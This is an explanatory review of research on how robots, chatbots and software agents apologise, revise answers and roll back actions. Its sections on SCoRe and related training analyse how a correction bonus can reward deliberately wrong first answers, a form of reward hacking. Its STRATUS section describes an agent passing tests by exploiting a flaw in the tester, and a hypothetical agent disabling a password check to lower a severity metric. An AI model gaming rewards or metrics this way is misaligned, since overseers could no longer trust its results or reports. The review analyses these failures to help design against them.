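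After a misplaced or dropped piece, people trusted the robot more if it apologised in either way than if it stayed silent. Trust did not differ significantly between the robot that fixed its mistake and the one that asked for help. But asking for help also gave the person a way to get the puzzle repaired, so this result doesn't show that repair is unimportant. With 54 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference. When the robot had only frozen, which left nothing to fix, neither apology produced a reliable benefit.

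An apology can also reduce trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Nesset and others in which a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had not responded to its first failure. A household robot might lose trust in the same way if it promised to avoid the cat and then ran over the cat's tail the next day.

Compensation may restore trust better than words. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), people worked online with a robot that repeatedly violated their trust and responded each time with a message. Compensation was the most effective response, increasing trust and willingness to work with the robot again. But trust is an incomplete measure of a corrective drive, because it can recover or stay low whether or not the robot has fixed its mistakes.

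### Apologies from language models

Language models apologise readily, even when they cannot check whether they made a mistake. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by telling it that its wrong answer a few days earlier had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and wanted to make things right, and only then asked what the topic had been.

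Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots can't genuinely apologise, because they lack self-awareness and moral agency. A serious apology also commits the speaker to changing their behaviour and making amends. The living-room robot has no more self-awareness than a chatbot, but its apology changes what it does next.

Chatbots often apologise without changing anything. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to challenge answers from 14 language models. The models apologised in 33% of 32,340 replies, and in 59% of those apologies they kept their original claim. Keeping the claim may well have been right, since the users challenged correct answers as well as wrong ones. But a user can't infer from the apology that the model made an error or corrected one.

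In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested whether models back their apologies with compensation and better conduct. They told two copies of the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had supposedly gone. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision, and then chose whether to cooperate in the next round. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always apologised when told they had refused to cooperate, and rarely when told they had cooperated. Mistral Large 3 also apologised when told it had cooperated and the other player had exploited it. In the version with no earlier history, it did so in all 30 trials, and both players then refused to cooperate every time.

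In a second experiment, a model that apologised could also take on some of its partner's penalty points. The table covers the trials in which the model had supposedly exploited its partner, leaving the partner with 10 penalty points and itself with none. The last two columns include only trials in which the model took on some of those points.

| Model | Trials with compensation | Average payment | Model then cooperated | Both then cooperated |
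|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 36% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% |

Mistral always paid, but did not cooperate again in 40% of the trials. Repairing past harm and behaving better afterwards are therefore separate abilities, and an evaluation needs to measure both. The living-room robot had some ability to improve its later behaviour but none to repair past harm.

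Paying may have helped persuade the other player. Gemini also cooperated after all 22 of its apologies without compensation, but its partner refused in 18 of those trials. However, Gemini chose when to pay, so the payment may not have caused the difference. The models also gave up little by paying, because the payments didn't count towards any later score. And they were compensating for a choice that the researchers had made for them.

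Some of the bad conduct may have come from confusion. In one trial, Claude apologised, gave up two points and proposed that both players choose "Option A" so that they would do better, but Option A meant refusing to cooperate. Both players chose it.

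## Language models that revise their own answers

A wrong answer that nobody has used yet is the easiest mistake for a language model to repair, because the model only has to give a better answer. Researchers can also measure the repair easily by comparing both answers with a known solution. The correction rate is the share of wrong answers that a model corrects when it reviews its work. The false-correction rate is the share of right answers that it changes to wrong ones.

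In 2024, a language model that reviewed its own answers could easily make them less accurate overall. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) gave 500 competition mathematics problems to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model of that year. After each answer, they told the model that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any it found. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%, because the model changed wrong answers to right ones on 4.6% of the problems and right answers to wrong ones on 15.8%. It therefore corrected about 10% of its initially wrong answers (its correction rate) and made 30% of its initially right answers wrong (its false-correction rate).

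The researchers sent the same instruction after every answer, so it didn't indicate whether the model had made a mistake. The model often changed its answer anyway. Like the household robot, it was responding to something that sounded like a complaint.

### Why imitating corrections failed

An obvious solution is to collect examples of good corrections and train the model to imitate them. Kumar and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the first, they kept only conversations in which the model had corrected a wrong answer. In the second, they paired a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which the model gave a right answer and then kept it.

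| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Put right | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful revisions and unchanged right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pairs and unchanged right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
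| SCoRe, their own method | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The model given only examples of successful revisions changed even more correct answers to wrong ones than before, as might be expected, since none of the examples showed a correct answer that it should keep. Adding such examples prevented most of these errors, but in one case the model then never changed whether an answer was correct.

Kumar and colleagues found two causes. The first is that the examples contained mistakes the model had made before training, and training changes which mistakes a model makes. As training went on, the model became better at correcting the answers in the examples and worse at correcting its new ones.

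The second cause is that a model can do well in training without learning to correct anything. It can write its best first answer and then repeat it, which may score as well on the training problems as real correction. Ordinary reinforcement learning removes the first cause, because the model practises on answers it has just written, but it doesn't remove the second. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded the model for its second answer, both answers improved but the gap between them did not grow.

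### Two training stages and a bonus

SCoRe, short for Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning, makes it harder for the model to earn reward without revising its answers. In the first stage, the model is rewarded only for its second answer, and a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. Since it can't raise its score by improving the first answer, it has to learn to write a better second one.

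The second stage trains both answers. Let r1 be 1 if the first answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let r2 be the same for the second. The first answer earns r1, and the second earns

r2 + α(r2 − r1).

The extra term rewards turning a wrong answer into a right one and penalizes the reverse. Kumar and colleagues set α to 10.

After this training, the model got 60.0% of the 500 problems right at first and 64.4% after review. It corrected 29 of its 200 wrong answers (14.5%, up from about 10% before training) and changed seven of its 300 right answers to wrong ones (2.3%, down from 30%). SCoRe therefore mainly taught the model when not to change an answer.

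The benefit of the review itself is modest. When Kumar and colleagues trained a model only to give good first answers, it got 61.8% right with no review. SCoRe's second answers scored 2.6 points higher, a difference of 13 problems. Leaving out the bonus reduced SCoRe's final accuracy to 62.6%, a difference of nine problems. The gain was larger in programming, where another Gemini model went from 52.4% to 64.6% on review after training, compared with 53.7% to 56.7% before.

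Whoever prompts the model decides when it starts and stops reviewing its answer. Kumar and colleagues trained it for only one revision. When they asked it for up to ten attempts at each mathematics problem, accuracy rose slightly after the second attempt and then levelled off.

### Whether a deliberate mistake could pay

A bonus for correction can create the same incentive as paying an agent to mend vases that it has broken. Adding up SCoRe's rewards over both answers gives these totals:

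| First answer | Second answer | Total reward | Total when α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 + α | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 − α | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

If α is above 1, a model that knows the right answer earns the most reward by giving a wrong one first and then correcting it. With α = 10, this earns more on average even if the model recovers the right answer only one time in five, because the expected reward is 0.2 × 11 = 2.2, compared with 2 for being right both times.

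Whether training teaches the model to do this depends on which rewards count towards the first answer. Designers can also credit an action with later rewards, multiplied by the discount factor γ. The first answer would then receive

r1 + γ[r2 + α(r2 − r1)].

The model would receive a reward of 1 + γ for two right answers, and γ(1 + α) for a deliberate mistake followed by a right answer. The deliberate mistake gives a higher reward when αγ is above 1.

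Kumar and colleagues set γ to 0, so the first answer receives credit only for being right. A deliberate mistake therefore loses a point and gains nothing. When the model writes its second answer, it can no longer change the first, so it can't earn more by changing r1.

With γ = 0, the bonus doesn't favour revising an answer over keeping it, although Kumar and colleagues describe it as a reward for progress. If the first answer was wrong, a right second answer earns 11 and a wrong one earns 0. If the first was right, they earn 1 and −10. The difference is 11 in both cases, so on average the bonus makes the second answer count eleven times as much in training. The part that depends on r1 can't change which second answer is best, for much the same reason that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

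There is no evidence of deliberate mistakes in first-answer accuracy, which rose by 7.4 points in mathematics and fell by 1.3 points, or two problems, in programming. The penalty that keeps first answers from changing is weaker in the second stage (a tenth as strong for mathematics), so the way SCoRe assigns credit is probably the more important protection. When Kumar and colleagues tried γ = 0.8, the model stopped revising its answers. But they used α = 1, which makes αγ only 0.8, so a deliberate mistake would not have increased the total reward in that experiment either.

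Others have since seen training lower the quality of first answers. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to write and revise short programs. They gave both answers credit for the same total,

(r2 − r1) + g·r1,

where each r is the share of tests that the program passes. With g = 0, the total depends only on the improvement, and training often increased it by making the first program worse.

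Cho and colleagues chose g = 0.5. Under their formula, two perfect programs then earn 0.5, while a program that fails every test followed by a perfect one earns 1, so the model still has an incentive to make deliberate mistakes in its first answer. Even so, one model's first-answer accuracy rose from 9.0% to 45.0%. One possible reason is that small models barely change their programs between attempts, so training that improves the second also improves the first. The incentive is evidently not enough for a model to learn to make deliberate mistakes, but it would be unwise to rely on this with a more capable model.

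A designer can remove the incentive to make mistakes on purpose and then correct them by rewarding the first answer enough. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, trained models to respond to objections. Their reward includes one point for a right first answer and one for a right final answer, which rises to two if the first answer and the objector's answer were both wrong. A model that answers correctly both times therefore earns two points, and a model that gets the first answer wrong on purpose can earn at most the same.

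### Errors in a model's own text

A model may fail to correct an error because it doesn't know the right answer, or because it never checks. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by showing models the same error in two places. In one version, a user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model must continue its own reply, which already begins by saying that the answer is 3.

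Tsui measured the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text)/(accuracy with the error in the user's text).

A model's blind spot is the proportional drop in its accuracy when an error is in its own reply rather than in the user's message. A model that reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the user makes the error, but in only 28% when the error is in its own reply, has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 openly available models that did not use extended reasoning. The tests ranged from trivial questions to mathematical solutions containing real mistakes by language models. Among closed models, Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

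When Tsui added the single word "Wait" after the error, the average blind spot shrank by 89.3%. DeepSeek-V3, for example, went from 56.7% correct answers to 90.2%. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason at length, scored 90.8% without the added word.

Tsui traces the problem to training examples. People who write example answers usually leave out their false starts. In the ordinary training collections that Tsui examined, a typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on". The typical example contained 30 such words in one large collection written by reasoning models and 170 in another. Training Llama-3.1-8B on just 5,306 examples from one of these two collections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%.

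However, Tsui planted the errors in the models' replies, so the 64.5% figure doesn't measure the share of mistakes that models overlook in normal use. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's text. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these, and may not have known the right answer for the rest. Every item in the main benchmark contains an error, so the benchmark can't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

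The results still suggest that developers can improve attribution inexpensively by passing an agent's work to another copy of the model as if someone else had written it. In the salary case, the second copy might notice that the channel had 400 members even if the first had overlooked it. This check would not help if neither copy knew that salaries were confidential.

### Practising on planted errors

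If models rarely see corrections in training, one approach is to plant errors in correct solutions and train models to fix them. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried this with three small models on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training solutions, they replaced one to four steps with wrong ones. They followed each wrong step with the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the right step. The models learned to write the admission and the correction, but the training did not reward them for writing the error.

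The models learned to handle planted errors very well. Wu and colleagues then tested them on errors that had arisen naturally in matching models trained only on correct solutions. The share of errors recognised fell from 94% to 8% for Qwen2.5 on Sudoku, and from 83% to 20% for Gemma 3 on multiplication. Overall accuracy rose by about ten points for two of the models on Sudoku, and otherwise by less than five points or not at all.

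Unfamiliar errors don't fully explain this. Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 planted errors for each of 100 natural multiplication errors and looked for exact matches. For every model, at least 95% of the natural errors had one. The context of the errors differed, however. Redoing a step can expose a planted error, because the model might have got that step right on its own, but it may well reproduce a natural error, which occurs where the calculation tends to go wrong.

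Qwen2.5 did better on multiplication, where it recognised 78% of the natural errors, but it corrected only 40% of them. In a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it repeated the original mistake. Similarly, an agent that sent a file to the wrong address could admit the mistake and then send the file there again. Recognising an error and knowing a better action are separate abilities, and training can improve one much more than the other.

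These results also make Tsui's 76.0% harder to interpret, because that test used errors written by researchers or by other models. A model that handles those errors well may still overlook its own. SCoRe and later reasoning models avoid part of this problem by training on the model's own output, though this requires a reliable way to check the answers.

### "Are you sure?"

Users often object to an answer without giving a reason. A model will abandon right answers if it changes its answer every time, and keep its mistakes if it never does. Lee (2026) measured both effects in four small open models in *Room to Reconsider*. Each model first chose one of four options. Lee then wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could reply freely before choosing again.

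The result depended on how much the model could write. When Qwen3-4B had at most 96 tokens for its reply, its accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by 1.3 points, though the difference was small enough to be chance. With up to 1,024 tokens, its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The longer replies increased its correction rate from 12.3% to 43.2% and its false-correction rate from 8.4% to 13.6%, but the extra corrections outnumbered the extra false corrections.

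A short token limit often cuts a reply off before the model has finished checking its answer. Even with a limit of 1,024 tokens, 6% of Qwen3-4B's replies were cut off. In those cases the model abandoned 38.7% of its right answers, compared with 12.4% when it finished. This may be partly because harder questions need longer replies. But an evaluation that allows only short replies can make a model look easily swayed when it would have reached the right answer with more tokens.

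The 5.7-point gain may not come entirely from the objection. The model gave its first answer as a single letter, without writing out any reasoning, and reasoned only after Lee challenged it. It might have gained as much by reasoning before its first answer. Multiple choice also makes correction easier, because a model that switches at random from a wrong answer has a one in three chance of landing on the right one. With an open question, a random new answer would almost always be wrong.

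### When a review does more good than harm

Whether a review helps depends on the two rates and on how often the model was right to begin with. Let a be its accuracy before the review, c its correction rate and k its false-correction rate. The wrong answers make up a share 1 − a of the total, and the review puts right a fraction c of them. The right answers make up a share a, and it spoils a fraction k. The change in accuracy is therefore

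(1 − a)c − ak.

This is positive when c is greater than a(c + k), so the review helps if

a < c/(c + k).

Lee calls this the break-even rule. With short replies, Qwen3-4B had a break-even accuracy of 12.3/(12.3 + 8.4), or 59%. Its accuracy before reconsidering was higher, at 65.8%, so reconsidering lowered its score. With long replies, the break-even accuracy was 76%, and reconsidering raised its score.

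Larger models can also lose accuracy when they revise their answers. In *MatSciBench*, Zhang, Gan and colleagues (2026) asked five such models, including GPT-4.1 and none using extended reasoning, to answer 1,025 college-level materials science questions, look for problems in their answers, and then revise the answers. Across the five models, revision corrected 233 wrong answers (a correction rate of about 14%) and spoiled 342 correct ones (a false-correction rate of about 10%).

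| Model and task | Right at first | Correction rate | False-correction rate | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, mathematics | 52.6% | 10% | 30% | 24% | −11.2 |
| The same model after SCoRe | 60.0% | 14.5% | 2.3% | 86% | +4.4 |
| Five larger models, materials science | 67% | 14% | 10% | 58% | −2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, short replies | 65.8% | 12.3% | 8.4% | 59% | −1.3 |
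| Qwen3-4B, long replies | 66.0% | 43.2% | 13.6% | 76% | +5.7 |
| OLMo-2 7B, school science, long replies | 76.6% | 36.8% | 12.8% | 74% | −1.2 |

In the materials science test, the models corrected a larger share of their wrong answers than they spoiled of their right ones. Their accuracy still fell, because they had started with about twice as many right answers as wrong ones. A developer who looked only at the two rates might wrongly conclude that the review improved accuracy.

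When revision spoiled an answer, it was most often because the model criticised a sound solution and then changed it (69.6% of cases). Another 8.7% came from needless changes to rounding or precision. The instruction to look for problems may encourage this overcorrection. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, by 2.6 points, compared with 1.1 points on hard ones.

Zhang and colleagues also let the models write and run short programs while solving the problems. This improved four of the five models, whereas reviewing their answers made four of the five worse. A program does calculations without relying on the model's own arithmetic. Without such help, a model needs much the same knowledge to review its answer as to produce it.

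The break-even rule describes only the answers used to measure its two rates, and both rates can change with a new task or instruction. It also gives equal weight to spoiling a correct answer and repairing a wrong one, which is often a mistake when some errors do more harm than others. Within those limits, developers can use the rule as a simple check before they add a review to every task. They can also save the review for questions the model is more likely to get wrong.

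### Firmness without better judgement

A developer might try to stop a model from giving in to unfounded objections by changing its internal activity, which researchers call steering. Lee compared Qwen3-4B's hidden states when it kept a right answer after an objection with those when it abandoned one. The average difference is a list of numbers that Lee could add to the model's hidden states as it processed the objection.

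At one layer and a high enough strength, steering stopped the model from abandoning any right answers, cutting the false-correction rate from 6.1% to zero. But the correction rate also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, so accuracy did not change. Lee had made the model less likely to change its answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The likely reason is that, when a model has to answer without reasoning, its hidden states reflect a general tendency to change its answer. Lee tested this by training a probe to predict whether the model would change its answer, using only questions that the model had first got wrong. When replies were short, the probe also gave some indication of when the model would abandon a right answer. Its predictions for right answers were no better than chance when replies were long, apparently because the model's reasoning had come to matter more than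 its initial tendency.

Lee steered the Qwen models only while they answered without reasoning, so steering might work more selectively when they can finish reasoning. Better information about when to steer could also help. When Lee steered Qwen3-4B using the true answers to decide when it should stay firm, accuracy rose by 6.9 points. When the decision relied on an estimate of whether the first answer was right, accuracy rose by at most 0.4 points.

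Tsui reports a more encouraging result from steering. Shifting a model's hidden states towards those it has when reading a user's text led the model to correct more of the errors in its own replies. But the benchmark contains only errors, so a general tendency to change answers would look like an improvement. Lee's experiment shows why a steering test should also include correct answers.

Training can improve judgement to some extent. Abbasloo and Cheng tested Qwen3-8B against 17 other models and versions of itself, which argued against its answers. When Qwen was right and the challenger was wrong, Qwen ended on the right answer 53.3% of the time, so it often gave up correct answers. When the challenger was right and Qwen was wrong, it ended on the right answer 84.1% of the time. Training it with SCoRe improved its first answers but not its handling of these challenges.

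One training method has the model answer a question, argue against its answer whether or not the answer is right, and then judge that argument before answering again. The training rewards right answers and right judgments, and it penalizes abandoning a right answer as much as rejecting a correct objection. After this training, Qwen kept its right answers 88.9% of the time, and its final accuracy rose by 12.3 points.

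However, the model also became much harder to correct. When the challenger was right, it reached the right answer in only 53.3% of cases, down from 84.1%. Part of the gain therefore came from yielding to challenges less often. Its judgement also improved. If it had become equally firm without getting better at telling good objections from bad ones, it would have accepted about 43% of the correct challenges.

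Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on who is objecting. If exactly one side is right in each disagreement, the trained model does better than the untrained one when it is right in more than about 46% of disagreements. An agent that answers questions from the public may well be right that often, but one that takes instructions from an experienced accountant may not be, in which case it would do better to give way as readily as the untrained model.

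### Stronger models and a stricter test

Newer models gain less from training in self-correction. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model to flag a wrong step and replace it before continuing. The method raised average accuracy on four sets of problems by 2.7 points for DeepSeekMath-7B, but by only 0.6 points for the more recent Qwen3-8B. One likely reason is that recent models already correct themselves more often. Tsui likewise found little or no blind spot in models trained to reason at length.

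None of these studies measured both rates for the strongest models of 2026. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 on their questions but did not ask it to review its answers. Abbasloo and Cheng used Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge whether smaller models had given in without good reason. The failures of Gemini 1.5 Flash in 2024 are therefore a poor guide to how often a current model would make its answers worse.

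Higher accuracy makes the break-even rule stricter, because there are fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to spoil. To break even, a model that is right 95% of the time must correct wrong answers at 19 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 99% accuracy, a review that spoils 1% of the right answers must correct 99% of the wrong ones.

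## Rolling back the actions of software agents

An agent that has changed files, updated a database or sent a payment can't repair a mistake just by revising its answer, because the effects remain. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes the agent's context from the state of the world. The context is the running record of instructions, reasoning and tool results that the model reads before each step. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but it can restore the world only in part. If an agent emails the salary spreadsheet to the wrong person, cutting back the context removes the agent's record of the email, but the recipient still has the spreadsheet.

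### Four classes of action

Zhai and colleagues sort actions by what it takes to undo them.

| Class | What undoing takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (harmless to repeat) | Nothing | Reading a file |
| Reversible | An exact inverse | Creating a file, then deleting it |
| Compensable | A new action that makes up for the first, at some cost | Booking a ticket, then cancelling it for a fee |
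| Irreversible | No adequate remedy exists | Deleting the only copy of a file |

One classification of agent actions uses "idempotent" only for actions that leave the world unchanged. Programmers use the word more broadly, for any action that has no further effect when repeated. Closing an account twice has the same result as closing it once, but an agent that closed the wrong account still has a mistake to undo. An agent therefore needs to know both whether it can safely repeat an action and whether it can reverse it.

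Whether an agent can undo an action can depend on its access. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEx*, point out that software with full control of a file system can restore earlier versions, but it lacks that control inside an email service like Gmail. It can still make deleting an email reversible by saving a copy first. Actions can also become harder to undo over time. Deleting a misplaced salary file fully corrects the mistake if nobody has opened it, but only partly corrects it once people have read it.

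Better planning can't recover the losses from a compensable action the agent has already taken. Zhai and colleagues recommend changing the tools so that more actions are reversible, and leaving irreversible steps until late in the task. A travel-booking agent, for example, should check the visa rules before it buys a non-refundable ticket.

### Transactions and compensating actions

Databases handle half-finished work with transactions, which group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If a bank's database takes 100 euros from one account and then fails to add it to another, it restores the first account. This works because the database controls both accounts. An agent that books a flight with one company and a hotel with another doesn't control either company's booking system.

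In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, an alternative to a single transaction. Each step in a saga has a compensating action, and if a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order. Suppose an agent books a flight and then a hotel for a conference, but finds that the conference is full. It cancels the hotel for free and the flight for a fee of 50 euros. The customer has no unwanted bookings but has lost 50 euros, a loss that a true transaction would have prevented.

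The agent also has to decide how far back to go. In Zhai and colleagues' algorithm, it returns to the point just before the first action that conflicts with what the user wants. They tested this on tasks where users changed their instructions partway through, not on agents' mistakes. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, the results were about as good as starting again, and the agent discarded 14.6 times fewer completed steps. But the algorithm as published reverses every reversible or compensable action after that point, without checking which ones the user still wants. An agent that booked the wrong flight and then the right restaurant would overcorrect by cancelling both.

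### STRATUS and the no-worse rule

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies transactions to language-model agents that repair cloud services, which are programs running across many connected computers. One agent detects a failure, a second diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair, and a fourth undoes repairs that don't work. The first two can look at the system but not change it.

STRATUS judges each repair by a severity measure:

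severity = w₁ · alerts + w₂ · broken service guarantees + w₃ · unhealthy machines.

The weights are positive numbers, and a total outage counts as infinitely severe. A repair then proceeds as follows:

1. The repair agent records the current state and its severity.
2. It runs up to 20 commands. The software saves each one on a stack, together with the earlier state of whatever the command changed.
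3. It measures the severity again. If the severity is no higher than before, the repair stays.
4. If the severity has risen, the undo agent works back through the stack, starting with the latest command.

The order in which an agent undoes its changes matters. Suppose it changed a setting from A to B and then from B to C. Undoing the latest change first restores B and then A. Undoing the changes in the order they were made would restore A and then B, leaving the wrong setting in place.

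The rule allows a repair to make things worse for a while. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the severity starts at 15. The agent stops a program to upgrade it, which raises the severity to 22, and restarts it, which lowers the severity to 11. STRATUS keeps this repair. If the agent installs a faulty version instead, the severity reaches 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15. Customers might experience the worse state before it is undone, although the other agents never see it.

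Since every attempt ends no worse than it began, the severity between attempts can never exceed its starting value. This guarantee holds only if one agent changes the system at a time and undoing restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS therefore rejects commands it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can, for example by moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is still difficult when applications keep their own internal state or interact with outside systems.

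The rule protects against overcorrection because a repair that does more harm than good doesn't stay in place. It also keeps failed repairs from piling up. Chen and colleagues measured this benefit on 13 simulated failures, using OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Version of STRATUS | Failures repaired | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retries without undoing | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
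| Retries after undoing | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying helped very little unless the agent first undid the failed attempt. The best competing agent with the same model repaired six of the 13 failures. On another set of 18, STRATUS repaired 50.0% and the competing agent 9.2%. These were small tests of a 2024 model in simulated clouds. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, found that most evidence for rollback and similar practices comes from code repositories and test systems, and very little from agent applications in real use.

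### When the measure is poor

The no-worse rule can catch only harm that the severity measure counts. Suppose customers can't log in, and the agent responds by switching off the password check. The alerts stop and the measured severity falls, so the rule allows the change to stay. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026) warns of similar failures, in which a service looks healthy even though an agent has applied only part of a change or a fallback mode has quietly relaxed policy enforcement.

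STRATUS benefited from a flaw in its own tests. In eight of the 18 failures in the second set, the agent restarted the failing programs one by one, and the fault disappeared because the testing software no longer recognised the restarted programs. Chen and colleagues note that restarting programs may not fix real faults that persist, such as a wrong setting or broken hardware.

The rule also keeps any repair that leaves the severity unchanged, so useless changes can accumulate. It doesn't distinguish rises in severity caused by the agent from those with other causes, so STRATUS may undo a good repair if a surge of new customers overloads the service during it. STRATUS's lock prevents interference from other agents but doesn't limit customer traffic.

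### Restoring the world and keeping the lesson

An agent that returns to an earlier state and forgets why may repeat its mistake. Two systems published in August and September 2026 restore the agent's context and environment but let it keep a lesson from the failed attempt.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and working files at every step. When a test program rejects the agent's work, the agent decides whether to continue or go back. To go back, it picks a saved step and writes a note about what failed and what to try instead. The software restores the context and files from that step, then adds the new note and any from earlier rewinds.

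In one task, an agent had to repair a program that reads astronomical images and then build a catalogue, while preserving six deliberately damaged test files. An agent without rollback repaired the program but ran the catalogue tool with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. It made new damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals, so it failed. Another agent started from scratch after each failure, which recovered the files but erased its repairs, and it never finished in 26 restarts. The agent with AgentRewind made the same mistake as the first, then went back to just before it ran the tool. This restored the original files and kept the repairs, and the agent completed the task.

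Across 82 engineering tasks, AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Starting from scratch with notes from earlier attempts reached 78.0%. Zhuang and colleagues also had the agent resume 50 failed runs from where each had ended. It completed 30% with rollback and 8% without. In these tests, the agent received reliable reports that something was wrong, so the results don't show how often it would roll back after an unfounded complaint.

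In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the agent can't decide on its own to roll back. It can request a review, and reviews also take place on a schedule, every four to eight steps by default and sooner when the last review found signs of trouble. A separate call to the same model reviews the work and decides whether to continue or go back. If it decides to go back, a selector looks for the latest saved step from which the agent can avoid the problem, to preserve as much good work as possible.

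Their system also restricts the agent's memory to the goal, facts about the environment, a history of earlier attempts and an analysis of the latest failure. It excludes claims about the agent's present situation. Suppose an agent in a simulated house finds a key in a drawer, picks it up, and later rolls back to a point before it opened the drawer. The memory should still include that the key is in the drawer, but no longer that the agent is holding it.

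Yu and colleagues tested three models on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require tools. Their method raised average success by 4.6 to 7.8 percentage points over an agent with no recovery method, and by 3.0 to 6.6 points over the best alternative for each model. Both teams also removed parts of their systems to see which ones mattered.

| What the agent had | AgentRewind, engineering tasks | Yu and colleagues, science tasks |
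|---|---|---|
| No rollback and no lesson | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| Rollback without the lesson | 51.2% | 69.4% |
| The lesson without restoring the world | 43.9% | 70.5% |
| Both | 87.8% | 76.8% |

In AgentRewind, either half of the rollback by itself did worse than no rollback. The version that didn't restore files still cut back the context, so the agent continued with a record that no longer matched its files. This probably explains the low score of 43.9%. The corresponding version by Yu and colleagues rolled back neither the context nor the world, and the lesson helped slightly.

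Rolling back too often may also do harm. On the science tasks, an older method called GA-Rollback rolled back about three times per task and, with the model in the table, succeeded in 53.5% of tasks, less than the agent with no recovery method. Yu and colleagues' system rolled back about once per task. The two methods differ in other ways, so the number of rollbacks may not be the only reason for GA-Rollback's lower success rate.

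### A payment request with no answer

AgentRewind restores files in the agent's workspace but can't undo requests to outside services. Suppose an agent asks a payment company to pay a supplier's invoice and gets no answer. The request may never have arrived, or the payment may have gone through and only the reply got lost. Retrying could pay the supplier twice, while not retrying could leave the invoice unpaid.

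When an agent sends a request and gets no answer, it first has to find out what happened, using a reference number it saved beforehand. The missing answer is not evidence of a mistake, so the agent has nothing to correct yet.

| What the payment company reports | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The payment went through | Record it and stop |
| The payment is in progress | Wait and ask again |
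| No payment has that reference | Send the request again with the same reference |
| Still no answer | Ask a person to check the bank account |

When an agent retries a payment request, it should reuse the original reference because the first request might still arrive late. A payment company that supports such references, known as idempotency keys, treats two requests with the same key as one payment. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) proposes building these keys into an agent's tools and logging each action before the agent takes it.

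The surrounding software should create the key that identifies a retry as a repeat of an earlier request. A language model writes each retry afresh, and Wang and colleagues point out that the new request may differ from the first, so a key derived from the original may not match. If the model writes "March invoice" the first time and "invoice for March" the second, a key computed from the text will change and the company may pay twice.

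Rollback can also cause a double payment. If the agent pays the supplier and then returns to an earlier step, its restored context contains no payment, so it may well pay again unless its note mentions the payment. The rollback must therefore leave the payment log unchanged. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) warns that recovery can also bring back a permission that somebody has since revoked.

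If an agent has paid a supplier twice, it can request a refund as a compensating action. It has to confirm the double payment first, because if it paid only once, the refund could leave the supplier with nothing.

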